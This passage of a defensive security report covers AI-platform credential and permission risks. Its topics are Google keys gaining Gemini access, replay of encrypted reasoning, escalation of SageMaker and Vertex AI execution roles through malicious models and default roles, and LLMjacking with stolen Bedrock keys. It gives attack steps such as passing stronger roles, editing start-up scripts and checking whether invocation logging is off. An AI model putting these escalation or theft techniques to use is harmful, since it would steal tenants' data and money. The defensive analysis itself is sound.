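| Preset organisation roles | Owner, reader | User, Claude Code user, developer, billing, admin, owner |
| Custom roles | For the organisation or one project | Reading them through the Admin API is Enterprise only |
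| What a key can be limited to | One project and selected types of operation | One workspace and an expiry date |
| Admin API | Organisation owners create Admin keys | Admins create Admin keys; unavailable on the Team plan |
| Rate limits | Per model, within each project | Per workspace |
| Spending limits | Per organisation and project, with an optional hard stop | Available; the Admin API's spend-limit functions are Enterprise only |
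| Network restrictions | List of allowed addresses; client certificates | List of allowed addresses |
| Federation | For API service accounts; a version for the coding agent Codex is in beta and needs a managed ChatGPT workspace | For service accounts, including administrative ones |
| Activity records | Audit Logs API | Audit logs; activity feed through the Compliance API |

### How public Google keys became Gemini keys

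Anthropic tells developers to keep API keys out of web pages, because anyone who visits a page can read its code. For more than a decade, Google told developers that this was safe with its keys for services such as Maps. Leon, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, published by the security company Truffle Security, showed how that advice became dangerous:

1. A developer creates a key for Google Maps and puts it in a public web page, as Google's instructions recommend. The key identifies the project for billing and gives no access to private data.
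2. Perhaps three years later, a colleague enables the Gemini API in the same Google Cloud project to build a prototype.
3. The Maps key now works for Gemini as well. Google doesn't notify anyone.

The key had no restriction on which services it could call, which was the default for new keys. It therefore worked for every service enabled in its project, including those enabled later. Anyone who copied the key could read files stored through the Gemini API, use up the project's quota and run up its bill.

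Truffle Security searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and found 2,863 working keys with this problem. Their owners included major financial institutions, security companies and Google itself. One of Google's keys had been public since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. The researchers confirmed that Gemini accepted this key by requesting a list of available models, but the test didn't show whether the project held any private files. The total also doesn't show how many organisations lost data or money.

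Truffle Security reported the problem on November 21, 2025, and four days later Google replied that the behaviour was intended. After seeing examples from its own websites, Google reclassified the report as a bug on December 2. In January it labelled the flaw a privilege escalation, in which a principal gains access it shouldn't have. PPC Land's *Google API keys hiding in plain sight now unlock Gemini AI* dates the public disclosure to February 26, 2026, when Google was still working on the underlying cause.

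Leon argues that the flaw was Google's, because developers had followed its instructions and their keys gained the new access afterwards. This is a better argument than Google's first answer, especially since Google's own staff had left affected keys on public pages. Google's answer had some basis, because tenants could restrict their keys and the console warned about unrestricted ones, so the problem could look like a customer's configuration mistake.

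On May 7, 2026, Google began blocking unrestricted keys that had long been unused. From May 28, according to Abbi Labs' *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?*, new keys from AI Studio, Google's site for Gemini developers, were "authorization keys" tied to a service account. These work only for Gemini by default. On June 19, Google stopped accepting any unrestricted key for the Gemini API.

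The June change fixed the main problem, as Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) acknowledges. An old Maps key can no longer gain access to Gemini just because someone enables a service. Truffle Security expected Google to reject all older "standard" keys in September. But Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of changes to Google's documentation, records that on September 26 Google removed the notice of that deadline. Abbi Labs' guide from late November lists only unrestricted standard keys as rejected.

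Standard keys with explicit restrictions therefore appear to still work. A smaller risk remains, because a developer can deliberately allow one key to call both Maps and Gemini and then publish that key in a web page. Companies should check for such keys, starting with the oldest.

Google doesn't include requests made with authorization keys in its usage metrics for service accounts. A company that checks those metrics for signs of a stolen key could wrongly conclude that nobody has used it.

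Truffle Security cites several victims' own reports of large bills, including one of $82,000 within 48 hours and another of $1 million. The developer with the $82,000 bill described a stolen Gemini key, which may not have been an old Maps key. The reports are better evidence of how much a thief can spend with a working key than of how often this flaw caused losses.

### Adding a power to an existing credential

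People usually decide how carefully to protect a credential when they create it. The Maps key owners' decision was reasonable until the keys could open private files. By then, copies of the keys were in web archives, and the owners couldn't get them back.

A host that adds a sensitive service should therefore require a new credential for it, or have the owner approve each existing credential that will gain access. The new authorization keys take the first approach. A warning when someone enables the service would help less, because the person enabling Gemini may not know that a colleague published a key three years earlier.

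Credentials on other platforms can gain powers in similar ways. A Bedrock role that may call "any model" gets access to new models as Amazon adds them. If a developer becomes an admin of the company's Anthropic organisation, any of their personal keys that isn't tied to one workspace also gets administrative powers. These cases are less dangerous than Google's because people normally keep those credentials secret. Even so, the company should allow each credential only the services and models it needs, listed by name, and review old keys whenever it enables a service or gives a key's owner a more powerful role.

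### Encrypted reasoning that worked outside its session

Many models write out intermediate reasoning that the developer doesn't show to users. A host can return this reasoning to the customer's application in encrypted form, and the application sends it back with the next request so that the model can continue. In August 2026 researchers found that encrypted reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could be reused outside the session that produced it.

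The OECD's *Flaw in Major AI APIs Exposes Hidden Reasoning and Sensitive Data* describes how weaker models could recover hidden reasoning, including the API keys and passwords in it. Researchers found thousands of private items in public logs. This is a short AI-generated summary, so its description of the flaw is more useful than its estimate of the scale.

The encryption stopped people from reading the objects directly, but it didn't tie each object to its original session. The audience check in federation provides a similar link for signed statements by tying each one to its intended recipient. Customers should treat encrypted reasoning as a secret and keep it out of public logs and bug reports, even though it looks like meaningless text. They should also avoid putting passwords and keys where a model can read them, since its reasoning may repeat them.

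### Abuse monitoring and zero data retention

Hosts can keep records of activity and of content (prompts and answers). Activity records cause less disagreement. Anthropic records every federated token exchange and request under the service account that made it. OpenAI lets companies archive projects but not delete them, and keeps their history to track usage and billing. Uploaded files are a separate category, and on OpenAI they count towards a project's 100 GB quota until someone deletes them. A company asking how long a host keeps its data therefore needs separate answers for activity, prompts and files.

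Some customers want zero data retention, which means the host doesn't store prompts and answers after handling a request. A hospital might want this because nobody can steal patient records that the host never stored. However, stored text helps the host detect misuse. Someone could divide a harmful project into many innocent-looking questions or spread them across several accounts. A filter that checks each request as it arrives needs no stored text, but it can miss a pattern that only becomes clear over several weeks.

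Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) uses evidence from four vendors to assess twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI models after training. Fifteen already have some supporting technology in commercial use. But Ansari's assessment of their readiness applies when the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium capability.

Ansari also points out that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs, and that the law in this area is less developed than the technology. Identifying customers can help a host that doesn't keep their prompts, but API customers are harder to identify than those running large training jobs, because programs send huge numbers of small requests.

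Customers who choose zero retention cannot use the Bedrock models that require data sharing. Anthropic also blocks direct calls from web browsers for organisations with zero retention, and no setting can override this. These calls return a 401 error even when the key is valid. The company can avoid this by sending requests from its own server.

Zero retention also makes it harder to investigate a stolen key. The company can log the prompts that pass through its own application, but a thief can use the key to call the API directly. Neither the company nor the host then has any record of the thief's prompts.

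## SageMaker, Vertex AI and Databricks: what a tenant's own jobs are allowed to do

On an MLOps platform, a tenant's code runs under an execution role, so anyone who can choose a job's code can use that role's permissions. For example, a data scientist who isn't allowed to open a patient record may still be able to start a job whose role has access to it.

### From a person to the data

On Amazon SageMaker AI, a person who wants to reach data through a job needs permission to start the job and permission to pass a role to it, and the role must allow access to the data. AWS checks the permission to pass a role, `iam:PassRole`, when a principal creates or updates something and names a role for it to run under; it isn't an operation that anyone calls directly. AWS's *How to use SageMaker AI execution roles* lists 17 operations that involve this check, including creating a notebook (an interactive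 page for writing and running code) and starting a training job.

The AWS Security Blog's *How to use the PassRole permission with IAM roles* gives three conditions for passing a role. The principal must have permission to pass that particular role, the role must be in the same account, and the role's trust policy must name the service that will use it. A trust policy states who may assume the role. SageMaker execution roles all have the same trust policy, which names SageMaker, so it doesn't control which employees can use which role.

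Suppose the hospital from the earlier examples trains its own model on discharge letters. Its data scientist can start training jobs and read a folder of anonymised letters. The hospital created a role called `records-training` for one approved job, and that role can read the full patient records.

1. The scientist tries to open a full record. AWS refuses, because no policy allows it.
2. The scientist writes a training script and starts a job, naming `records-training` as the execution role.
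3. AWS checks that the scientist may start jobs and pass this role, and that the role trusts SageMaker. All three checks pass.
4. SageMaker runs the script with temporary credentials for `records-training`. The script reads the full records and saves a copy with the job's output, which the scientist can open.

Every control worked as configured. The mistake was in step 3, where the scientist had permission to pass a role stronger than their own.

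This mistake is easy to make by copying AWS's documentation. For notebooks that start their own jobs, AWS offers a broad sample policy and a second one meant to "tighten the permissions". The second policy names individual storage folders and image repositories, but it still lets the notebook pass any role in the account to SageMaker. The AWS Security Blog recommends against this kind of wildcard in most cases, because it can give people unintended permissions.

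The hospital can fix step 3 by naming the one role that the scientist needs:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "iam:PassRole",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/anonymised-training",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": { "iam:PassedToService": "sagemaker.amazonaws.com" }
  }
}
```

A tenant with many roles can sort them into paths, which work like folders, and let each team pass only the roles in its own path. It can't use role tags for this, because AWS doesn't support them as a condition for passing a role.

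To work out what a person can really do, an administrator has to count more than the person's own policies. Let P(x) be the permissions of a user or role x, and R(u) the set of roles under which user u can run code of their choice. The user's real reach is

P(u) ∪ ⋃ P(r), for every role r in R(u)

A role in R(u) may be able to pass other roles, so the administrator has to add those too and repeat until no new ones appear. Such chains are normal. AWS's *Permissions management* describes one in SageMaker Studio, the platform's workspace for data scientists, where a person works under a profile role that passes an execution role to the training service.

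R(u) also includes some roles that the user can't pass. Grzelak points out in *Privilege escalation with SageMaker and there's more hiding in execution roles* that AWS checks PassRole only when someone sets the role. If a notebook already runs under `records-training`, a person who can change its start-up script gets that role's permissions without passing it. Grzelak is unsure whether to call this a vulnerability and leans towards "an unfortunate side effect" of the platform's design. Either way, the advice to treat permission to change start-up code as permission to act as the role seems right.

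CloudTrail doesn't log role passing (PassRole) as a separate event, so an investigator has to look at the entry for the job's creation, which names the role. The security company Elastic publishes a detection rule for this, *AWS SageMaker Execution Role Passed by Unusual Principal*, and rates it high severity.

### An interpreter that anyone with permission can call

The code interpreter in Bedrock AgentCore gives callers the same kind of access in fewer steps. AWS designed it for agents, but people and ordinary programs can call it too. A tenant can give a custom interpreter its own execution role, and Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* showed in 2025 that anyone with permission to invoke such an interpreter could send it code and act with that role. The caller didn't need PassRole, because whoever created the interpreter had already passed the role.

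Sonrai Security also found that this was hard to restrict or detect. AgentCore didn't yet have resource-based policies, and the central alternative was an organisation-wide deny policy, which an ordinary developer can't write. CloudTrail didn't record invocations unless the tenant turned on an extra, paid category of logging.

### Separate roles for people and for jobs

AWS's *Identity and access management*, part of a guide that AWS now keeps for historical reference, recommends separate roles for three groups of staff. Data engineers manage databases and the pipelines that prepare data. Data scientists get notebooks and the data they need for experiments. Machine learning operations (MLOps) engineers build the automated pipelines that train and deploy models. Large organisations may need several versions of the first two roles, so that one team can't read another's data.

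The guide also recommends separate machine roles for notebooks, data-processing jobs, training jobs and deployed models. Reusing the notebook's role for the jobs is convenient, but it gives everyone with a notebook every permission that any job needs.

These divisions would stop the hospital's data scientist from reading the records only if someone else controlled the code that runs under `records-training`. For example, the scientist could write the script, a colleague could review it, and an operations pipeline could start the job, so the scientist would not need to pass the role. But if the pipeline runs the scientist's code without review, the scientist can still read the records.

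AWS used to offer a tool, SageMaker Role Manager, that generated roles for these groups. In a 2024 copy of its *Persona reference*, the data scientist role could manage jobs and read storage, while the operations role managed deployed models and pipelines but could do neither of those things. AWS closed the tool to new customers on July 30, 2026, according to *Amazon SageMaker Role Manager*, and published templates to replace it. The compute template in AWS's *Role Manager availability change* limits its own storage grant to one bucket (a top-level storage container), but it also attaches AmazonSageMakerFullAccess, a ready-made policy that AWS describes as fairly broad.

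### Service agents on Vertex AI

Google's platform, which the research below still calls Vertex AI, also uses service agents, which are service accounts that Google creates and manages so that its services can use resources in a tenant's project. Unit 42's *Double Agents* describes the service agent that AI agents on the platform use. Google grants this service agent permissions by default, and an administrator who reviews only the accounts the hospital created will miss it.

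Google's equivalent of PassRole is the permission to act as a service account, which a user needs to run a job under an account the tenant created. A job that uses the default service agent doesn't require this permission, so there is one fewer check between the user and the data. Tenants can restore the check by supplying their own service account with only the permissions the job needs, which Google recommends for agents.

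### Permissions attached to the model itself

By contrast, Databricks, whose platform combines data storage with machine learning, uses its Unity Catalog to record permissions on the stored objects, including tables, files and models. Each object sits in a schema, which sits in a catalog. To use the hospital's summariser, a principal needs the `EXECUTE` privilege on the model and access to its schema and catalog. Reading a table requires `SELECT` instead. An administrator can grant a privilege on a whole catalog, and everything inside inherits it.

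When a job runs as the scientist, the catalog checks the scientist's privileges, so the attempt to read full records fails even if the underlying machine has broader permissions. An auditor can also look up a model to see who may use it, instead of reading every role in the account.

Databricks still has the execution-role problem. A job can run as a service principal, the platform's name for a service account, and anyone who controls the job's code then has that principal's privileges. A deployed model reads from the catalog with the privileges of the person or program that created the endpoint. Jobs must also have no other route to the data, because a job with a cloud role that can read the underlying storage directly can bypass the catalog.

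`EXECUTE` also lets its holder download the model's files. If the model is valuable, the hospital should instead let most people query the deployed endpoint, which returns answers without exposing the weights.

### What the defaults allowed

Many tenants don't design these roles themselves, because the platform supplies a default during setup. *ModeLeak* (Unit 42, 2024) tested such defaults on Vertex AI. *Shadow Roles* (Aqua Security, 2025) covered AWS, and *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, XM Cyber, 2026) covered Google again. In each case the code used permissions the platform had given it, so the problem differs from a failure of isolation, in which code breaks out of its worker.

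| Research | Starting point | What became reachable | What the provider changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42, November 2024 | Permission to create a custom job on Vertex AI | All storage and BigQuery (database) tables in the project | Google fixed it |
| Unit 42, November 2024 | A malicious model that the victim deploys on Vertex AI | Every other deployed model in the project | Google fixed it |
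| Aqua Security, 2025 | Code running under SageMaker's default role | Reading and writing in every storage bucket in the account | AWS narrowed the default and emailed affected tenants |
| Shparaga and Hasson, January 2026 | Permission to update an AI agent on Vertex AI | Chat sessions, agents' memories and stored files | Nothing at publication |
| Shparaga and Hasson, January 2026 | Vertex AI's read-only Viewer role | Full control of a computing cluster's main node, then storage and BigQuery | Nothing at publication |
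| Unit 42, March 2026 | Control of one deployed agent on Vertex AI | All stored files in the project, and some of Google's private software images | Google revised its documentation and recommended custom service accounts |
| Unit 42, 2026 | Control of one agent made with AgentCore's starter toolkit | Other agents' software, memories and interpreters | AWS added a warning against production use |

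The 2024 model theft is the clearest case of a minor-sounding permission that exposed a lot. The attack starts when a data scientist downloads a malicious model from a public repository and deploys it. Unit 42 built such a model and deployed it in its own test project. The service account that Google assigned to the model had read-only access, but it could read every other model deployed from the project. These included adapters, the small sets of extra weights that a company's own training adds to a language model. Google's console had disabled the export button for these language models, but the service account could copy the adapter files from storage.

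Google's fix closed both routes that Unit 42 had reported. Fourteen months later, Shparaga and Hasson found another route to the Custom Code Service Agent, the same kind of service agent that Unit 42's custom job had used. They tested Ray, a tool for spreading AI work across many machines. Google's console offered users with the Viewer role a link to a command line with full administrative rights on the cluster's main node. From there, these users could obtain the service agent's token and read and write the project's data. The agent's role also included permission to get tokens for other service accounts, but limits on the token blocked this.

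Fixing one route therefore didn't protect tenants from the next. The lasting remedy is to reduce the service agent's permissions or replace it with an account that has fewer.

In March 2026, Unit 42 found another limit that worked. The default token for agents had scopes covering Gmail, Google Drive and other workplace services, and tenants couldn't edit those scopes. But to use these services, an agent would also have needed permissions that Google doesn't grant by default, so Unit 42 didn't get into anyone's email. Google also confirmed that the service agent couldn't alter the software images that other customers' agents run on.

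On AWS, Aqua Security found that SageMaker's quick setup created a role that could read and write in every storage bucket, including those where other AWS services keep their scripts and deployment templates. Someone who can rewrite a template can add an administrator account to it and wait for a privileged colleague to deploy it. Aqua Security showed how a malicious public model could begin such an attack. When SageMaker loaded the model, it ran the model author's code under the default role, even if the user had turned off remote code in the library that came with the model. In the test, that code altered scripts belonging to Glue, AWS's data-preparation service.

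AWS limited the new default to buckets created during setup. SentinelOne's *Understanding Threat Vectors in Using Amazon SageMaker AI* notes that roles created before the change keep their broad access until the tenant edits them. SentinelOne also tested the default role's other permissions and found that the role could download software images from every repository in the account. It could also read any stored secret tagged for SageMaker, including secrets belonging to another team's workspace, and could create a user in an application's sign-in system and add that user to the administrators' group.

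These permissions came from AmazonSageMakerFullAccess, the same policy AWS attaches in its new compute template. According to AWS's current documentation, this policy also covers buckets with "aws-glue" in their names. The buckets in Aqua Security's test had such names, so a role with this policy can apparently still change Glue scripts after the fix.

AgentCore's starter toolkit repeated the pattern for AI agents. Its automatically created role applied to every agent in the account. The only remaining protection for agents' memories was an identifier that an intruder would have to know, but Unit 42 found that identifier in the software image that the same role could download. Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore* reports that users are now advised to stop using the toolkit and move to a newer command-line tool.

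Defaults other than permissions can also be unsafe. In June 2026, Unit 42 disclosed a flaw in Google's software development kit for Vertex AI. If a user didn't choose a storage bucket for uploading a model, the kit built a predictable bucket name from the project's ID and region, and didn't check who owned the bucket. An attacker who had already created a bucket with that name could receive the model and replace it before deployment. The attacker needed no access to the victim's project (The Hacker News, *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads*, 2026). Google fixed the flaw in version 1.148.0, and Unit 42 saw no sign that criminals had exploited it.

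### Who is at fault for an unsafe default

AWS told Aqua Security that SageMaker and the other services were "operating as expected", but also said it had resolved the issue by changing the default policies. Google told Shparaga and Hasson that its services were "working as intended", although it passed the report to its product team.

The providers base their argument on shared responsibility, under which the tenant controls access. AWS tells customers to make sure users can't pass roles with more permissions than those users should have. Only the hospital knows which folder a job needs, and a default narrow enough to be safe for everyone would stop many first projects from running. Aqua Security found the same trade-off outside the cloud companies. Ray creates a role with full storage access on AWS, and Aqua Security observes that projects often grant such broad access to avoid breaking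 features.

But quick setup is for people who don't want to write policies, and providers can expect many of them to keep the default role. AWS narrowed SageMaker's storage access without removing quick setup, so the original grant was much broader than it had to be. The providers' argument is also weaker when their own examples are unsafe, such as the sample policy that lets a notebook pass any role. Tenants can't rely on scanning tools to find the problem either. Datadog Security Labs catalogued 65 ways to gain extra permissions on AWS, and the open-source tools it evaluated missed 27 of them.

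It is fair to blame a tenant for a default that it could see, understand and change. AWS now says that the AgentCore toolkit's roles "should never be used in a production system", so a company that deploys one today bears most of the responsibility. Companies that deployed one before Unit 42's report had no such warning. The Ray case is Google's fault, because nobody who assigns a role called Viewer would expect it to include administrative control of a machine.

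Tenants have to fix old roles themselves, even when the provider caused the problem. AWS can't safely narrow the permissions of a role that has been in use for two years, because it doesn't know which jobs depend on them. It can notify the owner, as it did after Aqua Security's report.

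## Stolen Bedrock keys in October 2026: what happens when a valid credential is misused

LLMjacking means using stolen credentials to run language models at someone else's expense. The platform usually works as designed: it verifies that the credential is genuine, checks that a policy permits the call, runs the model and charges the tenant.

*AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) describes how intruders took AI credentials from platforms where developers build and run software. Wiz, a cloud security company now part of Google, traced what happened to some of the stolen keys. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) follows one company's Bedrock key, labeled Case A, from the theft until defenders dealt with it.

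### Case A, from the first test to the flood

The company had given its key to a vendor, whose servers used it heavily. Within 30 minutes of the theft at the vendor, someone made a single call with the key from a home internet address. The call was part of a one-minute sweep that tested stolen keys from several organisations. The caller tried Claude Fable 5.1, which failed, and then Claude Opus 5.5, which worked.

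For the next four days the key received only 14 to 120 unauthorised calls a day, all from the same small program. A second stolen key showed the same pattern, with its calls about a minute apart from those on the first, so Read and McCarthy infer that one program was checking that both keys still worked.

Then the thieves called many of the models in Bedrock's catalogue once each, using dozens of addresses. Every call worked except the one to Fable. A few hours later, a script looked up the account's quotas, and 22 seconds after that the bulk traffic began from the same address. Within half an hour, a second machine was checking quotas and models region by region, making more than a thousand calls in under a minute.

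Over thirty hours, the thieves made about 800,000 calls. About 90% succeeded, and three quarters of those went to Anthropic's Opus models. Bedrock throttled only about 6% of all calls, meaning it refused them for exceeding a rate limit. The key's policy allowed global inference profiles, and the thieves sent every call through them, which spread the load across regions.

### What an hourly quota would have changed

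The thieves averaged about 7.4 calls a second over thirty hours. About 720,000 calls succeeded, or 24,000 an hour. At that rate, eighteen seconds produced as many calls as the busiest day of checking.

Suppose the tenant had limited the key to q successful calls an hour. The thieves could then have made at most

30 × min(q, 24,000)

successful calls. A quota of 1,000 an hour would have held them to 30,000, a cut of about 96%. A quota of 10,000 would have allowed 300,000, a cut of 58%, and one above 24,000 would have done nothing.

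These quotas are invented, and the right figure depends on the tenant's traffic. A company whose vendor uses the key heavily might need the quota of 10,000. Legitimate calls would also count towards the quota, so the vendor's application would have started to fail during the flood. That failure would at least have made somebody look. The tenant should limit tokens (the fragments of text that hosts use to measure usage) as well as calls, because a thief restricted to 1,000 calls can make each one longer.

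### Seven controls against the same theft

| Control | When it would have acted | Likely effect | Cost to the tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token that expires in an hour | Within an hour of the theft | Ends the access before the flood | The vendor has to support token renewal |
| Network condition listing the vendor's addresses | First test call | Blocks every call from outside those addresses | Legitimate calls fail if the vendor changes addresses |
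| Model restriction that excludes Opus | First test call | Blocks the models the thieves used most | Someone has to approve each new model |
| Ban on global routing | Start of the flood | Slows the thieves down | Less spare capacity at busy times |
| Quota of 1,000 calls an hour | About three minutes into the flood | Cuts successful calls by about 96% | Legitimate calls fail during unusual peaks |
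| Spending alert | Some way into the flood | Reveals the misuse but doesn't stop it | False alarms, and staff on call overnight |
| Model invocation logging | First test call | Records what the thieves asked | Storage, and a second copy of sensitive text |

A short-lived token looks decisive here largely because the thieves waited four days, which they may not have needed to do. For *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, hrbrmstr (2026) planted fake AWS credentials on decoy servers, and a thief tried them on Bedrock within ten seconds of each theft. If most stolen tokens lasted an hour, thieves would presumably start the flood at once, and an hour at Case A's rate would still allow 24,000 successful calls. A thief who remained inside the vendor's systems could also keep collecting new tokens.

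The network condition is the strongest of the seven in this case, provided that it lists the permitted addresses. A list of forbidden addresses would achieve little. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes a related campaign in which almost every request came from a different address, with more than 220 used against a single target. Changing addresses doesn't help a thief if only approved ones are accepted. But the vendor needs fixed addresses for this to work, and if it shares them among its customers, a thief who is also a customer may get through. A thief who sends the calls from the vendor's own servers would also get through.

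The effect of a model restriction depends on which models the tenant needs. If the tenant's application runs on a small, cheap model, the thieves can call only that model, and each call costs less. A tenant whose application needs Opus 5 would still leave that model open to them. Opus 5 already accounted for 36% of their successful calls, and they could have moved the rest of their traffic to it.

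Banning global routing would have removed the easy way around each region's limits, but the thieves could still have called regions individually. The hospital in the earlier examples needs this ban anyway to keep patient data in Europe.

A spending alert would not have gone off for four days, because the hundred calls made in that time cost very little. If it had gone off two hours after the heavy traffic began and an engineer had disabled the key an hour later, the thieves would have made about 72,000 successful calls, a tenth of the actual total. Much of the traffic ran overnight, so a company with nobody on call would probably have taken longer than an hour to disable the key.

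Invocation logging may also deter some thieves. In 2024 the security company Sysdig found traces of a program for sharing access to models. According to its documentation, the program would not use any AWS key with logging enabled. This protection is weak if a thief can use the stolen key to change the logging settings.

The best chance to catch the theft came before the volume-based controls would have reacted. CloudTrail records the IP address and client software behind each Bedrock call, even when invocation logging is off. The key was normally used from one vendor's servers, but it was now being used from a residential IP address with an unfamiliar program. An alert for that change would have given the tenant four days' warning, though it would also produce some false alarms, mostly when the vendor moves its servers or updates its software.

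### When the stolen key opens more than a model

All seven controls depend on the thieves continuing to use the key they stole. On November 28, 2025, an intruder used a much more limited key to become an administrator. Brucato and Clark (2026) reconstruct the intrusion for Sysdig in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*.

The victim had left the credentials in a public storage bucket alongside data for its AI models. The credentials belonged to a user who had restricted permissions on Bedrock but could also change the code of Lambda functions. One function had an execution role with administrative permissions. The intruder replaced that function's code, and the new code used those permissions to create new keys for an administrator, eight minutes after the credentials were stolen. As with SageMaker's start-up scripts, the intruder didn't need permission to pass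 a role.

The intruder then used 19 principals, including a user with full access to Bedrock. After checking that invocation logging was off, they called nine models. They also started a large GPU server, for unclear reasons, and shut it down after five minutes.

Brucato and Clark think the intruder relied on a language model to write code and make decisions. Their evidence is good, though indirect. One script tried to download a code repository that doesn't exist, and the intruder tried to enter accounts whose numbers were made up, such as 123456789012.

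The restrictions on the first user's Bedrock access no longer mattered once the intruder had more powerful credentials. An organisation-wide service control policy permitting only approved models would have applied to the new administrator too, because the victim's account was a member of a larger organisation. Brucato and Clark recommend such a policy and tighter limits on who can change a function's code.

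### How LLMjacking became a trade

Sysdig named the practice in May 2024, after observing thieves who had taken cloud credentials from a web server with a known, unpatched flaw. Their script could check credentials for ten AI services. At that stage it only tested what each credential could do, without running any real prompts.

Sysdig estimated the worst case for a victim from Bedrock's limits and prices for Claude 2. The limit was 500,000 tokens a minute in each region, at an average of $0.016 per thousand tokens, and Sysdig assumed that the thief used up the limit in four regions all day:

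500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080 a day

The figure would have been $11,520 in a single region, which gives a fair idea of how much a regional restriction can save. This was a maximum, not an actual bill. Later that year Sysdig raised its estimate to more than $100,000 a day for a newer model, and it recorded over 85,000 Bedrock requests on July 11, 2024, according to CyberInsider. Case A involved about 640,000 calls a day, more than seven times as many.

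In 2024 a tenant also had to request access to a model before using it. Sysdig called this a "speed bump", and thieves soon learned to make the request themselves. AWS has since made new models available immediately, so that small delay has mostly gone.

Some early thieves used stolen access to run their own businesses. Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked* describes one such business, a sexual role-play chat site, which the researchers discovered because they had logged every prompt and answer. By January 2026 the thefts were more organised. Techzine reports that the security company Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions against decoy AI servers in about five weeks, in a campaign by three connected groups that divided the work of finding, testing and selling access.

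*The rise of LLMJacking* (2026), by Google Threat Intelligence Group and Google's incident-response business Mandiant, reports the largest losses. Fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day at some victims and reached $1 million in total at others, according to *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026). *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes a thief who made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, or at least 17 a second, over twice the rate in Case A.

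Google expects criminals to prefer LLMjacking to cryptojacking, in which they mine cryptocurrency on a victim's computers. A comparison with the 2025 intrusion suggests that LLMjacking can cost victims far more. The GPU server in that case cost $32.77 an hour, while model calls worth $100,000 a day cost about $4,170 an hour, as much as 127 such servers. The thief also doesn't have to find the servers first.

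Thieves increasingly sell stolen keys to people who run "LLM Mixers", gateways that combine many stolen keys and resell access to the models behind them. Sugue describes one that offered unlimited access to advanced models for about $60 a month while passing nearly $1 million in charges to a single victim. A legitimate reseller would need about 16,700 monthly subscriptions to cover that bill. The mixer's operator pays nothing for the models, so he can profit from a few hundred customers at a price no legitimate reseller can match.

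Demand may also come from distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Two of the platforms attacked in October blamed distillation for their break-ins. Read and McCarthy treat it as one source of demand, alongside ordinary resale.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that sell protection against the problem. Brucato and Clark list Sysdig's own detection rules among the remedies. Wiz and Mandiant both belong to Google, whose cloud competes with AWS, so their reports don't independently confirm each other. Because incident-response firms see the victims who were hurt badly enough to call for help, their figures are good evidence of how fast losses can grow but poor evidence of how often a stolen key leads to a large bill. The decoy experiment by hrbrmstr is more independent, since it appears on a personal blog. It supports the claim that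 thieves test keys on Bedrock within seconds, but it can't confirm the losses because the credentials were fake.

### Who pays for the thief's calls

The charge first goes to the tenant's account. Hosts can argue that the tenant should pay it, since every version of shared responsibility makes tenants responsible for their credentials. When Permiso published its experiment in 2024, AWS told SC Media that its services were "operating securely, as designed" and that the researchers had deliberately ignored good security practice.

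That is a reasonable answer to someone who leaves a key in public. Case A is harder because three parties contributed to the loss. The vendor lost the key, the tenant had given it access to many models through global routing, and AWS served hundreds of thousands of calls that looked nothing like the key's earlier use. The tenant might try to recover the money from the vendor. But Zeabur, one of the platforms attacked in October, is closing because of its incident, and a claim against a company in that position may be worth little.

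The case for making the host pay is strongest when the victim had never used language models. Google found several such victims, and in those cases the intruders had switched the services on. A host can easily see that an account with no history of model use has started spending thousands of dollars an hour, and it can ask the owner before continuing. The host loses nothing by letting the calls run if the tenant always pays, but tenants have less reason to protect their keys if the host always does, and the host can't always tell a theft from a successful product launch. A sensible compromise would have the host pay any charges above a low default limit until the tenant deliberately raises it.

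Without a rule like that, a refund depends on the contract or on the host's goodwill. A tenant should find out before an incident whether its host promises refunds, how quickly the tenant must report a theft, and what evidence it must supply. Logs that separate the thief's calls from the tenant's own will help with a claim.

A hard spending cap avoids much of this dispute. Suppose, for illustration, that each successful call in Case A cost ten cents. The flood would have cost $72,000. A cap of $1,000 a day would have blocked the key after 10,000 calls, about 25 minutes in. Even if the thirty hours had spanned three calendar days, the loss would have been at most $3,000.

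The objection to a cap is that it blocks the customer's calls as well as the thief's. A thief who exhausts the hospital's budget at two in the morning also stops the hospital from summarising discharge letters until someone raises the limit. An error in the host's figures could also trigger the cap. Dina (2026) reports in *An AWS billing bug sent users estimated charges* that a pricing mistake at AWS in July 2026 produced estimated bills of up to $2.5 trillion, including one of $2.5 billion for a customer who owed $0.19. An automatic cut-off tied to those estimates would have cut off customers whose usage was normal.

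This is a good argument against one cap for a whole company, but a weak one against caps on individual applications or vendors. The hospital could set a low cap on its vendor's key and a high one, with an early alert, on its own discharge-letter program. If someone then stole the vendor's key, the cap would interrupt only the vendor's service.

AWS announced something close to this on December 1, 2026. *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Bedrock Gateway lets administrators choose which models each user or group may call, set a dollar limit, and optionally block further spending. PR Newswire's *Amazon Bedrock新增成本控制与智能路由功能*, an AWS press release in Chinese, adds that the gateway enforces the budget before a request reaches the model. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* describes the feature as a preview with details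 still unknown. A gateway can only count the requests that pass through it, so a tenant that adopts one should check whether its keys can still call Bedrock directly and deny them any other route to the models.

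## The Fireworks AI breach: when the platform holds its customers' secrets

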